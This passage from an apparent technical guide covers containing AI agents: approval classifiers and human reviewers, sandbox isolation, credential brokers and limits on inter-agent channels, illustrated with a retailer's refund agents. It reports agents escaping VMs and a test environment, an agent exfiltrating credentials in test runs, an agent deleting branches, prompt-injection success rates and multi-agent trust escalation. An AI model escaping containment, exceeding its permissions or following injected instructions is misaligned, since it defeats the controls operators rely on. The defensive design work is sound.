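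Anthropic has since reported better figures. In its study with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode adds. Anthropic commissioned that test, and Willison (2026), who proposed the dual-LLM pattern, wants more independent confirmation.

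Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while scripted sessions still started in manual mode.

OpenAI's comparable system reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. On synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions.

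Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results and can look things up. It can therefore check where a job number came from, but hostile text in a result can also reach it. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when the agent had full access and 6% with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the figures may be out of date.

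Adding another reviewer may not help. Jing and colleagues placed a second model behind their most accurate one and required both to approve. This removed the only wrong approval but blocked another 171 legitimate requests. They also found that a reviewer can seem strict when it is malfunctioning. In one run with a small model as the reviewer, the gate blocked all 80 forbidden actions, but 58 of them only because the model's answer was in the wrong format. The same setup let through only 10 of 80 permitted actions.

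### The reviewer's workload

Suppose again that 10 of the retailer's 10,000 daily actions are harmful. The rates in this table come from studies of coding agents, so they only illustrate what might happen with refunds.

| Reviewer and source of the rates | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's original figures | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
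| Auto mode, ambiguous requests from Ji and colleagues | 1.9 | 8.1 | 1,980 |
| People, Anthropic's paid testers | 1.4 | 8.6 | Not reported |

The second row is a pessimistic extreme, since most of the retailer's actions are routine lookups and small refunds.

With the rates in the first row, auto mode would block about 48 actions a day, and only about one in six of them would be harmful. False alarms outnumber real ones because harmless actions are far more common. A person could check all 48 in 24 minutes, at 30 seconds each. Auto mode would also miss about 620 harmful actions a year. The retailer would lose about $25,000 if each were a false $40 refund, or expose the order histories of about 620 customers if each sent one to the wrong person.

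Having people review 10,000 actions a day at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours, full-time work for ten or eleven people. Reviewing only the most consequential 2% would take about 1.7 hours, but would miss harmful actions outside that 2%, probably including false claims for $40. Thirty seconds is also too short to phone a courier. In the same 1.7 hours, a person could investigate ten large refunds for ten minutes each.

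People who approve prompts without scrutiny would add little protection when a good model has already checked the commands. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 planted commands, and the testers rejected only six of those 116.

### Approval as a boundary

Some designers argue that a fallible reviewer cannot be a security boundary. Bhattarai and Vu keep language models out of their checker for this reason. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect systems like theirs to give firm guarantees, and they warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent.

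Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If each harmful request had an independent 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten would pass is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, which would limit the chance to 43% for consecutive attempts. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, but a reviewer may well make the same decision every time it receives the same request.

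The opposing argument is that fixed rules cannot judge intent. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work on a project's shared server. A rule against deleting branches would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the cleanup that developers often want. Whether the deletion was right depended on what the user meant, and the command did not include that information.

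These positions are compatible if fixed rules limit the possible damage and reviewers decide only within that limit. A mistaken approval can then do no more damage than the retailer has already decided it can bear. Auto mode has moved partly in this direction, since Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, even at the user's request. But this safeguard is weaker than removing the network connection, because the classifier still has to recognise such an action.

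### Assigning actions to reviewers

The retailer can sort its actions by asking four questions in order:

1. Could a single mistake cause a loss that the retailer cannot accept? If so, refuse the action and remove the agent's access to it. If the business needs the action, a person should carry it out.
2. Do reliable records settle whether the action is allowed? If so, let a fixed rule permit or refuse it.
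3. Would a wrong approval be cheap or easy to reverse? If so, use a model to review the action, or permit it automatically if a review would cost more than it saves.
4. Is there a person with the knowledge, evidence and time to judge it? If so, ask them. If not, refuse.

For the third question, a review pays for itself if:

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, d is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and c is the cost of the review, including the cost of wrongly blocking harmless actions. If one refund in 1,000 is false, a $40 refund has an expected loss of 4 cents. Thirty seconds of review by someone who earns $24 an hour costs 20 cents, so human review would lose money even if the reviewer made no mistakes. For a $4,000 refund, the expected loss is $4, and the same review saves money if the reviewer catches more than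 5% of false claims. Large refunds probably attract more fraud, which would strengthen the case for review.

L has no obvious value when Mailer reveals a customer's address to a stranger. The formula also treats a hundred losses of $40 the same as one loss of $4,000. The retailer should therefore first rule out the losses it cannot accept.

| Action | What remains to be judged | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
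| Accounts looks up the order in a claim | Nothing | Automatic permission |
| Accounts refunds $40 to the original card, within the daily total | Whether a $40 claim is true | Automatic permission |
| Mailer answers a customer in its own words | Whether the reply promises something that the retailer has not agreed to | A model |
| Accounts runs a new script in its sandbox | Whether the effects match the task | A model with a report of the effects |
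| Accounts refunds $4,000 | Whether the sofa was damaged | The support manager, with the photographs |
| Accounts asks for access to another system | What else the access would allow | An engineer |

If too many routine actions reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises changing the boundary instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. For example, if the support manager receives 200 refund requests a day, mostly for sofas the courier has already recorded as damaged, the retailer could write a rule allowing refunds up to a fixed amount based on the courier's record. The manager would then have more time for claims that records can't settle.

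## Confining the environment an agent runs in

Rules and reviewers will sometimes allow the wrong action, and the damage then depends on what the agent's code can reach. When Accounts runs reconcile.py, for example, the script could run directly on an employee's computer, with access to every file the employee can open, or in a sandbox that holds one order file and has no network connection.

To build such a sandbox, the retailer has to choose how to separate it from its host, the machine it runs on. The retailer then has to decide which files, connections, credentials and resources to put inside.

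### Five kinds of isolation

The kinds of isolation differ mainly in how much software the agent's code shares with the host. The kernel matters most because it controls the machine's files, memory and devices. A program that exploits a flaw in a shared kernel could take over the whole machine.

A process sandbox runs a program on the user's ordinary system, but the kernel blocks its access to certain files and network connections. Seatbelt does this on macOS, and bubblewrap does it on Linux. A container gives the program its own view of files and processes but still uses the host's kernel. Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself, which reduces the container's access to the host's kernel.

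A virtual machine (VM) has its own operating system and kernel, and the processor keeps the VM's memory separate from the host's. Software on the host, called a virtual machine monitor, imitates devices such as disks and network cards. A microVM's monitor supports only a few devices. Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud service uses, is a well-known example. A full VM usually supports many more, so it can run a complete desktop system.

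| Isolation | Shared with the host | What a flaw could expose | Start-up and running cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and any files and software that the rules leave open | The user's files, or the whole machine if the flaw is in the kernel | Very low | A developer's agent working with the tools on their own computer |
| Container | The kernel | The host and every other container on it | Low, apart from loading packages | Code from people who already trust one another |
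| Container with gVisor | The hardware, a smaller part of the kernel, and sometimes stored files | The host, usually only if the kernel or its settings are also flawed | Slower system calls and file access | Many short jobs for different customers |
| MicroVM | The hardware, a small monitor and the host's virtualisation code | The host and its other VMs | A fraction of a second to boot, plus memory for another kernel | Code that may be hostile, with a new machine for each job |
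| Full VM | The same, but with a larger monitor | The host and its other VMs | A full boot and more memory | Work that needs a complete operating system |

*SideKernel* (2026), which describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on macOS, argues that microVMs are safer than containers because an agent would have to break out through the virtual machine monitor before it could attack the host's kernel. The separation is less complete on Linux hosts, where part of the virtualisation code runs inside the host's kernel. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but has that kernel enforce a policy. *SideKernel* leaves open whether microVMs are safer than Seatbelt, since that depends on what the attacker can do.

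The size of the monitor seems to matter. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a researcher at the security company asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model built for security work, to escape from an ordinary full VM. The researcher counted three successes, although one only crashed the host. The third came after the researcher installed the newest versions of the VM software. Against Firecracker, the agent crashed the host but did not escape, though the researcher thinks it might have with more time.

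Containers with separate kernels can still share resources. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) notes that gVisor containers started from the same template may share stored files on the host. Timing differences can then leak information between containers, much like Lampson's covert channels.

Figures for the overhead of isolation come from different machines, so they are only a rough guide. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and 20 to 40% to reading files in sequence. The model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so the connection delay was at most 1% of the response time.

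*Tracekit Box* (2026) gives each agent job its own Firecracker microVM and puts Firecracker's boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. If a boot takes 200 milliseconds, a 50-millisecond script takes five times as long in a new microVM. *Sandlock* (2026) makes a similar objection to using containers and microVMs for very short scripts, and proposes a process sandbox with a target start-up time of under 10 milliseconds.

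Loading packages and data can also take a long time. *Readie* (2026) reduces this delay by keeping snapshots of containers in which common packages are already loaded. For each script, the software estimates which snapshot will start fastest, copies it, runs the script in the copy and then destroys the copy. This shortened both start-up and total time in a test with 15,000 scripts, but each script is still isolated only by a container.

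Speed is a minor concern for the retailer because its agents propose only one action every nine seconds. Reader opens attachments from strangers, so a microVM for each attachment would be worth the delay. An engineer who uses a coding agent on a laptop might reasonably choose a process sandbox, because the agent needs the tools already installed there.

### Files

Restricting where an agent can write is easier than restricting what it can read. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default permissions for Codex, which runs in a process sandbox. Codex can write only in the project folder, and even there it cannot change its own configuration or the project's hooks. But it can read most files that the user can, because compilers and other tools depend on libraries and settings all over the machine. OpenAI acknowledges that some of those files may contain passwords or keys.

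The write restriction also leaves a gap, because the agent could alter a tool in the project folder that the user's editor might later run outside the sandbox. Software that checks only the agent's own commands would not stop this, since the harmful code runs in a different program.

Separate environments allow tighter limits because the designer starts with nothing and adds the necessary files. Claude Cowork can receive a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without permission to delete. Anthropic warns that software must work out where a link leads before checking whether the agent may open the target. Otherwise, a link inside a permitted folder could give the agent access to a file outside it.

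The retailer could give reconcile.py read-only access to the order file and write access to an empty folder for the report. The script could still write a false report, but it could not alter the orders.

### Network

An agent with a private file and an open network connection can send the file anywhere. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, therefore recommends blocking connections except to known destinations. It also recommends restricting which DNS servers the agent can use to look up web addresses, because the lookups can also carry data out.

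How a sandbox restricts network access matters as much as which destinations it allows. A designer can set an environment variable that points programs to a filtering proxy, but a program can ignore the variable and connect directly. A rule in the host's kernel can force all traffic through the proxy. Removing the sandbox's network device is stronger still, because programs inside then have no network device to connect through.

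A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply finer rules, such as allowing a program to read a payment record but not create one. Decryption makes the proxy more complex and gives it access to all the decrypted data. The retailer can avoid the problem for reconcile.py by having ordinary software download the day's payments and place them in the sandbox as a file.

### Credentials

Some code does need to call a service that requires a key. The designer can still keep the key out of the sandbox by using a broker, a program outside the sandbox that adds the key to outgoing requests. Willison describes how this works in Deno Sandbox, a hosted service:

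1. The user gives the service a key and names the hosts where it may be used.
2. The sandbox receives a random placeholder instead of the key.
3. The agent's code puts the placeholder in a request, as if it were the key.
4. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the key before forwarding the request.

An agent that read every file and all the memory in the sandbox would find only the placeholder, which has no value elsewhere. The agent could still learn the key if it broke into the broker or if the service repeated the key in a reply. *Tracekit Box* addresses the second possibility by removing the key from responses. It inserts the key in only one part of a request, and only for exact hostnames. It blocks the key or its placeholder anywhere else in the traffic that its proxy can read.

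None of this stops an agent from using the key. If Accounts could send any request to the payment provider through such a broker, the broker would attach a valid key even to a refund to the wrong card. It would be a confused deputy, using the retailer's authority to carry out instructions from an agent that a stranger may have misled. The adapter described earlier avoids this by requiring a permit for the exact refund before it uses the key.

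Giving an agent a more limited credential also limits misuse. Claude Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the host's password store and gives the VM a token with fewer permissions, valid for one session. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own access.

### Resources and lifetime

An agent's code can also harm the host by filling its disk or starting processes until nothing else can run. Limits on memory, processor time and storage prevent this, but the host or the virtual machine monitor has to enforce them, because an agent that gains administrator rights inside the sandbox could remove a limit set there. A monthly cap on cloud spending does not protect the host, because a runaway program can stop it within minutes.

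Limiting how long a sandbox exists prevents one job from leaving state behind for the next. Superuser, the magazine of the foundation that hosts Kata Containers, quotes a speaker who recommends a short cycle of starting an agent, running it and deleting its memory. The foundation stands to benefit from this advice, since Kata gives each container its own lightweight VM. Trail of Bits gives similar advice, but its reason is that a capable agent then has less time to search for a flaw.

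Files that the agent wrote to a shared folder remain after the sandbox is deleted. If reconcile.py saves a second script beside its report and somebody later runs that script, it runs with that person's permissions. The retailer should therefore keep only the report.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic combines these boundaries differently in three products, partly because their users differ in how well they can judge what an agent is doing.

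| Product | Isolation | Where code runs | Cost | What the user has to judge | What a misbehaving agent can damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Container with gVisor | Anthropic's servers | Starting a container | Nothing | Temporary files in the container |
| Claude Code | Process sandbox | The user's computer | Little delay | Shell commands that need extra access | The project folder |
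| Claude Cowork | Full VM | The user's computer | Booting a VM | Which folders to share | The shared folders |

The chat service claude.ai runs code in a container whose files disappear after the session. The code cannot reach the user's computer, so Anthropic's main concern is to protect its own servers and isolate customers from one another. These limits also make the agent less useful, because it has no lasting workspace and can't open the user's files.

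Claude Code works directly on the user's machine. Its sandbox lets the agent read files and write in the project folder, but blocks network connections by default. A process outside the sandbox decides whether each command must run inside it. Anthropic points out that a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can lead this process to run a command without the sandbox.

Claude Code sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs of one exercise, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. Either a network block or limits on what the agent could read could have stopped it. A sandbox that allows broad reading provides only the network block.

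After the exercise, Anthropic's staff discussed the prompt in the company's chat system, and somebody pointed out that other internal agents read those messages. The staff added distinctive text to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Claude Cowork originally ran the agent entirely inside the VM. No program outside could grant a command an exception, which made the boundary hard to bypass by persuasion. But if the VM failed to start, the agent could not respond. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and kept code execution inside, so the agent can now help the user fix a broken VM. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the VM still restricts which files and connections the code can use. Two of the VM's six main protections work from outside its kernel and would still hold if an agent gained full control inside the VM.

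Tools that the user installs through the Model Context Protocol also moved out of the VM, partly because some need to work with other programs on the host. They now run like any other software on the computer, so the VM does not confine a harmful one.

Cowork uploaded a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account through an approved domain, even though the sandbox, in Anthropic's words, "worked perfectly". Anthropic now treats each domain on its list as a grant of every function the agent can reach there. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations.

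The fix is a proxy that requires the VM's own session token, so it checks what a request contains as well as where it goes. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere for the agent.

If Accounts is allowed to connect to the payment provider to read the day's totals, it may also be able to issue refunds or change where the retailer's income goes. To prevent this, the retailer would need a read-only key and a proxy that rejects every other key.

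Anthropic concludes that gVisor, the virtual machine software and other established components held up, while the parts it built around them failed. In the Cowork case, the faulty part was Anthropic's own proxy. This is a reason for designers to avoid unnecessary custom parts, but the Trail of Bits result suggests that an established VM can also fail against a skilled enough agent.

### Isolation against visibility

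Many companies run security software that records what programs do on each computer and looks for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Cowork to these companies, their security teams asked why this software could not inspect the agent. The VM that confines the agent also hides its activity, because everything inside the VM appears as one process from the host.

Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. If a hostile attachment started searching Reader's VM for credentials, the retailer might find out only when someone read the logs.

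The retailer could install monitoring software inside the VM, but an agent with administrator rights there might disable it. Records kept outside the VM are harder for the agent to alter. The network proxy can log connections, the credential broker can log each use of a key, and the host can log changes to shared folders. These logs would show an attempt to send data out, but not a search that stayed inside the VM.

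In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer Kingscote (2026) prefers several nested layers of isolation with monitoring in each. Kingscote says the hard part is then processing millions of early warning signals fast enough to change the rules while the agent is running. A small retailer is unlikely to manage that, but it could automatically shut down any sandbox that tries to reach a forbidden address.

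### Which controls, and how strong

NVIDIA treats three controls as mandatory and recommends six more. Its list specifies what to restrict, but an agent may be able to bypass the same control much more easily in one product than in another.

A separate scale tries to measure that difference. It first appeared in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project that a developer announced on a personal blog and published on GitHub. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* dates the project to March 2026. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation, resources, files, network, credentials, actions and logging. It gives each layer a score for strength, which *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a copy of the scoring rules, defines as follows:

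- 0: nothing enforces a restriction.
- 1: the program in the sandbox can ignore, avoid or reverse the restriction.
- 2: separate software enforces the restriction. The program cannot avoid it from inside, but an operator can change it.
- 3: the kernel enforces the restriction, and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4: hardware enforces the separation, or the resource is absent from the sandbox.

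The table applies these scores to NVIDIA's controls.

| NVIDIA's control | Status | How the scale would score it |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known destinations | Mandatory | 1 for a proxy that programs can ignore, 3 for a filter in the kernel, 4 for no network device |
| Block writing outside the project folder | Mandatory | 2 for checks by ordinary software, 3 if the sandbox contains only that folder |
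| Block changes to the agent's configuration files | Mandatory | 3 for a list of protected paths that the kernel enforces |
| Block reading outside the project folder | Recommended | 3 for a restricted folder, 4 for a separate disk |
| Sandbox the whole development tool and everything it starts | Recommended | No separate score |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel through virtualisation | Recommended | 4, compared with 2 for an ordinary container |
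| Ask the user about each exception | Recommended | No score, because a person enforces it |
| Supply secrets without showing them to the agent | Recommended | 3 for placeholders, 4 for an external broker |
| Clear out old code and secrets | Recommended | 4 for a new file system in each session |

NVIDIA's three mandatory controls deal with the simplest ways to steal data or run code outside the sandbox, and a process sandbox can provide all of them. The scale gives its top isolation score to virtualisation, which NVIDIA only recommends. The scale also has layers for resource limits and logging, which are not among NVIDIA's nine controls.

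NVIDIA is more specific about exceptions. It recommends that a company block access to its most sensitive files, with no user override, and allow ordinary work in the project folder except for changes to configuration files. The company can then list the few other operations a task needs. Everything else should fail unless a user approves that particular case.

Under the taxonomy's rules, a sandbox addresses data theft only if its file, network and credential layers each score at least 2. The hosted service E2B, which uses Firecracker, scores 4 for files and 2 for its network, but only 1 for credentials because agents can read them. Claude Code scores 3 for files, 3 for its network and 1 for credentials, so neither product meets the data theft standard despite strong isolation. TechRadar notes that nearly all of the taxonomy's scores come from documentation instead of tests, and the developer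 describes them as awaiting review.

High scores would not have prevented the loss through Cowork's approved domain. The user's credentials were outside the VM, and the agent read only files it was allowed to read. But the network rule checked only where requests went, not what they contained. The taxonomy has a separate score for how finely a control can distinguish cases. A list of destinations scores 2, and rules about the content of requests score 3.

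The strength score also describes a type of mechanism, not the quality of a particular product. The full VM in the Trail of Bits test used hardware virtualisation, so under the score's definition it would get a 4, the same as Firecracker.

### The dispute over whether sandboxing is enough

In 2026, agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Experts disagree about what the escape implies for sandboxing. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Green (2026) describes his role as refereeing other people's arguments.

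Some experts blame the particular sandbox. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted by Willison, thinks that even a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped this way with the right software around it. He thinks people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. TechRadar's article similarly argues that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. Its author runs Coder, which sells software for hosting development environments.

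CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* offers more direct support. It reports that none of the security company's attacking agents has escaped its design, which has seven independent layers. The claim is encouraging, but it comes from a vendor describing its own product, and it is hard to assess without knowing how capable the agents were or how long they tried.

The opposing argument is that a useful sandbox has to provide services, and each service gives a capable agent more software to search for flaws. For example, an agent that writes software needs to download packages. Green reports that in the OpenAI case the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package service, which was their only permitted connection. Even a perfect kernel and perfect VM software would not prevent this, because the designer deliberately let the agent use the service.

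The Trail of Bits test extends the argument to the isolation itself. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) writes that the practice "won't work" and quotes the researcher's conclusion that an off-the-shelf VM has too much attack surface, meaning too much software that an agent can probe. But the test used one researcher's development machine, which ran an older version of Linux, and the agent had explicit orders to escape. The agent failed to escape Firecracker in the same test, which is evidence that better-built isolation helps.

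People also disagree about how hard it is to build better sandboxes. An OpenAI developer quoted by Kingscote agrees that sandboxing is important but says the way companies train and test agents makes it harder than "just put it in a sandbox". Kingscote thinks an ordinary sandboxing product may be enough for a coding agent on a laptop, but that tests of hacking ability need a system of isolation and monitoring.

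Outsiders cannot easily assess companies' sandboxes because companies publish little about them. A TechRadar writer tried to score OpenAI's environment from public statements but could not score several layers. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens says he understands why a company might not want to publish a detailed description, but argues that more people examining a system will find more of its problems. He also argues that researchers need to build sandboxes that are harder to escape.

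The evidence so far supports the first group on isolation, since purpose-built isolation has withstood the one public test described here. It also supports the second group on services, because a flaw in a permitted service can defeat even the best isolation. The retailer's exposure therefore depends on what each agent needs. Reader can open attachments in a microVM with no network, and reconcile.py can work from files that other software has prepared. The engineers' coding agent needs a package service, so the retailer has to patch and monitor that service as part of the boundary.

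## Limiting what interacting agents can pass to one another

Designers usually build a sandbox around one agent. Even if the Reader and Accounts agents are each well confined, Reader still has to send summaries to Accounts, and the same channel can carry a false claim, a stranger's instruction or another customer's data. Agents can also affect one another through shared memory, files, caches and services such as a package server. A designer who inspects each sandbox separately may miss these connections.

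### Connections in the refund system

The retailer meant its agents to work in a line:

```
customer's email → Reader → Accounts → Mailer → customer
```

Reader can influence Accounts directly and Mailer indirectly, and Accounts can influence Mailer. No agent can influence one earlier in the chain. An engineer then adds a folder of case notes that all three agents can read and write, so that each can see what the others have done.

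```
Reader ↔ case notes ↔ Accounts
             ↕
           Mailer
```

| From | To | Before the folder | What the folder could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Accounts | Direct | Free text that the usual summary would have left out |
| Reader | Mailer | Only through Accounts | A false note that a refund has been approved |
| Accounts | Mailer | Direct | Payment details that Mailer does not need |
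| Accounts | Reader | None | Payment records, to the agent that opens strangers' attachments |
| Mailer | Accounts | None | A note that changes a later refund |
| Mailer | Reader | None | Other customers' addresses |

A store that n agents can all read and write gives them n(n − 1) one-way channels to one another, or 6 for three agents and 380 for 20. A gate that checks tool calls would probably not block these messages, because each agent is only editing a file in a folder it is allowed to use.

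### How much partitioning helps

Suppose the retailer grows to 20 agents, and each has an independent 1% chance of compromise in a given month. Assume that a compromise always reaches every connected agent. If the retailer divides the agents into separate groups of g, the expected number affected is:

20 × [1 − (1 − 0.01)^g]

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one member of a group is compromised, in which case the whole group is.

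| Arrangement | Expected number affected | Chance that any agent is affected | Chance that all 20 are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connected | 3.6 | 18% | 18% |
| Four groups of five | 0.98 | 18% | About 6 in a million |
| All isolated | 0.2 | 18% | Practically zero |

Partitioning agents into groups limits how far a compromise spreads, but does not make one less likely. When the risk per agent is small, halving the size of the groups roughly halves the expected number of agents affected.

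The weakest assumption is that the agents fail independently. If all 20 agents use the same model and receive the same hostile email, an attack that works on one may work on all. In the extreme case, where either all of them fail or none does, the expected number affected is 0.2 however the agents are partitioned.

A compromise also doesn't always spread. If a compromised agent had a 10% chance of taking over each agent it could write to, and it could write to 19 others, it would take over 1.9 of them on average, and each of those could do the same. In a group of five, it could write to only four others and would take over 0.4 on average, so the compromise usually wouldn't spread.

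The calculation also counts every agent equally, although losing control of Accounts would be much worse than losing control of Reader. The retailer should therefore separate the agents that read strangers' text from those that can pay or send, instead of making the groups equal in size. The groups also have to be really separate, which is hard to establish when they share services.

### Designing the permitted channels

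Agents need some connections to be useful, so the designer has to decide which to allow and what they may carry. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends a matrix of which types of agent may communicate. In the refund system, the matrix would permit two of the six directions, Reader to Accounts and Accounts to Mailer. The communication graph is then fixed, provided that software outside the agents enforces the matrix and no agent can add a connection. However, the agents can't complete work that needs a connection the designer didn't foresee. If Mailer needs to know whether a customer has written again, somebody has to change the graph or look up the answer.

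The graph determines who may communicate, but a permitted message could still contain anything. FINOS also recommends filtering messages so that agents can exchange only authorised types and formats of data. For example, Reader's message to Accounts could have three fields: a four-digit order number, one of eight kinds of problem, and a yes or no for whether the customer attached a photograph. This format allows 160,000 possible messages, so each carries about 17 bits. A free-text summary of 500 characters can carry about 3,300 bits, easily enough for an instruction or a stolen address.

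A mediated queue is a convenient place to enforce both rules. Reader submits its message to ordinary software, which records the sender, checks the recipient against the matrix and the fields against the type, and holds the message until Accounts collects it. Agents should not be able to create, name or list queues, because a queue's name can also carry a message. FINOS also recommends authenticating and encrypting all messages between agents. This prevents an outsider from forging or reading them, but a hijacked Reader can still send false messages that pass authentication.

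The queue can also make the flow one-way. Accounts then cannot send payment records back to Reader, where a hostile attachment could try to steal them. The queue should give Reader the same response whatever Accounts does, because even a "queue full" message passes information about Accounts to Reader. One-way flow does not protect Accounts from what Reader sends. It also prevents Accounts from asking Reader a question, so a claim with no order number has to go to a person.

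Separate stores prevent agents from passing content to one another through the case notes. FINOS recommends giving each type of agent its own database or schema, encryption keys, cache, temporary files and service accounts. This would keep Mailer out of the payment records, but 20 copies of Reader would still share one cache, and a hostile email to one copy could leave malicious content there for the others. The retailer could instead give each case its own folder and delete it when the case closes.

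Quotas limit how much a permitted channel can carry. If Reader handles 500 emails a day and may send one typed message for each, it can pass Accounts at most about a kilobyte a day. FINOS adds circuit breakers, which automatically cut off a failing agent before its errors spread.

FINOS acknowledges that these controls slow down work and are complicated to run, and that monitoring every message becomes expensive as the number of agents grows. Its guidance contains no measurements, so it gives little help in deciding which controls are worth using. It suggests using specialised agents to watch the others. Such a monitor would read text from every agent, including text written by strangers. If it could also write to every agent, it would reconnect them all, much like the folder of case notes. The monitor should therefore output only an alarm with fixed fields, sent to a person or to ordinary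 software.

### How a report gains unearned trust

Anthropic describes using a subagent, an agent that works for another agent, to read untrusted content and return structured facts instead of the raw text. The subagent has the same role as the quarantined model in CaMeL. Reader could do this for Accounts, reducing a long email about a lamp to order 4471, "arrived broken" and "photograph attached". If the email also told Accounts to change the refund card, Reader would have no field for passing that on. Adding a free-text field such as "other remarks" would remove this protection, because Reader could copy the instruction into it.

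Anthropic also warns of the opposite effect, which it calls multi-agent trust escalation. If the main agent trusts a subagent's report more than an ordinary tool result because the report comes from within the same system, the subagent becomes a new route for prompt injection.

For example, a stranger writes that a supervisor called Dana has already approved a $4,000 refund. Reader, reporting in free text, sends Accounts "Sofa damaged, refund approved by Dana." Accounts would probably have doubted this claim in a customer's email, but coming from another agent, it sounds like a checked fact. If Accounts saves it as a case note, Mailer will receive it from an even more trusted source. Nobody has verified the claim at any step. Careless summarising is enough to cause this, even if no agent has been hijacked.

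Authentication does not help, because Reader really did send the message. The missing information is where the content came from. A provenance label supplies it by travelling with the message as a separate field:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Sender | Reader |
| Source of the content | Email from an outside address |
| Integrity | Untrusted |
| Who may receive it | The customer and staff |

The retailer's policy can then require that an approval come from the approvals system. The sentence about Dana fails this test however many agents have repeated it. Software outside Reader must attach the label, based on what Reader has read, because a hijacked Reader would label its own report as trusted. The label must also stay with the content in memory and case notes, following the propagation rules described earlier. If an agent drops the label when saving a note, the next agent to read the note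 will make the same mistake.

Structured facts also need a trust label, because a field such as "Arrived broken: yes" still records a stranger's claim. Anthropic describes a trade-off between giving agents different levels of trust and becoming vulnerable to escalation. One way to reduce this conflict is to assign trust levels to data instead of to agents.

### When two agents follow their rules and still leak

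Labels on messages work best when data moves in a form software can track, but an agent can also reveal information by asking a question. Kaptein and colleagues consider a financial institution where an information barrier separates an advisory agent from a trading agent. The barrier keeps advisers' knowledge of confidential deals from the people who trade. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. The reply may leave the advisory agent with information from both sides of the barrier, even though neither agent has broken its own rules.

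The request can also leak information. Suppose the advisory agent is allowed to read deal files but not send them to the trading side, and the trading agent is allowed to answer questions about the market but not open deal files.

| Step | Advisory agent's rules | Trading agent's rules | Shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory opens the file on a secret takeover of company X | Allow it | Not involved | Advisory has data from the advisers' side |
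| Advisory asks how quickly the market could absorb five million shares in X | Allow it, because the message contains no text from the file | Allow an answer from public prices | The request crosses the barrier |
| Trading sells the bank's shares in X | Not involved | Allow it | Trading has received a request from an agent with deal data |

The trading side eventually acts on a hint about the takeover, but an inspector who read either agent's log alone would find only permitted steps.

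To prevent this, the gate needs the shared record in the last column (Σ in the earlier history rules). Kaptein and colleagues propose keeping it in a ledger that stores, for each active task, the highest sensitivity of the data accessed, any barrier tags and the delegations between agents. Their rule blocks an action that involves one side of a barrier if the ledger shows that the agent has accessed data from the other side. In the example, the gate would stop the request at the second step.

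The ledger matters even more when there is an intermediary. The advisory agent might send its question to a research agent, which passes it to the trading agent. Because the research agent has never opened a restricted file, only the record of the delegation connects the question to the deal. Kaptein and colleagues say that when a subagent finishes, at least its highest sensitivity level and barrier tags should pass back to the agent that delegated the task. They leave open how much else should pass back.

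Kyvvu's reference implementation uses eventual consistency, so copies of the ledger may briefly disagree until they all receive an update. If the advisory agent opens the file and sends its question a tenth of a second later, a checker with an old copy may let the question through. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that their system may miss violations when many agents act at once, and suggest strict consistency for the most sensitive barriers.

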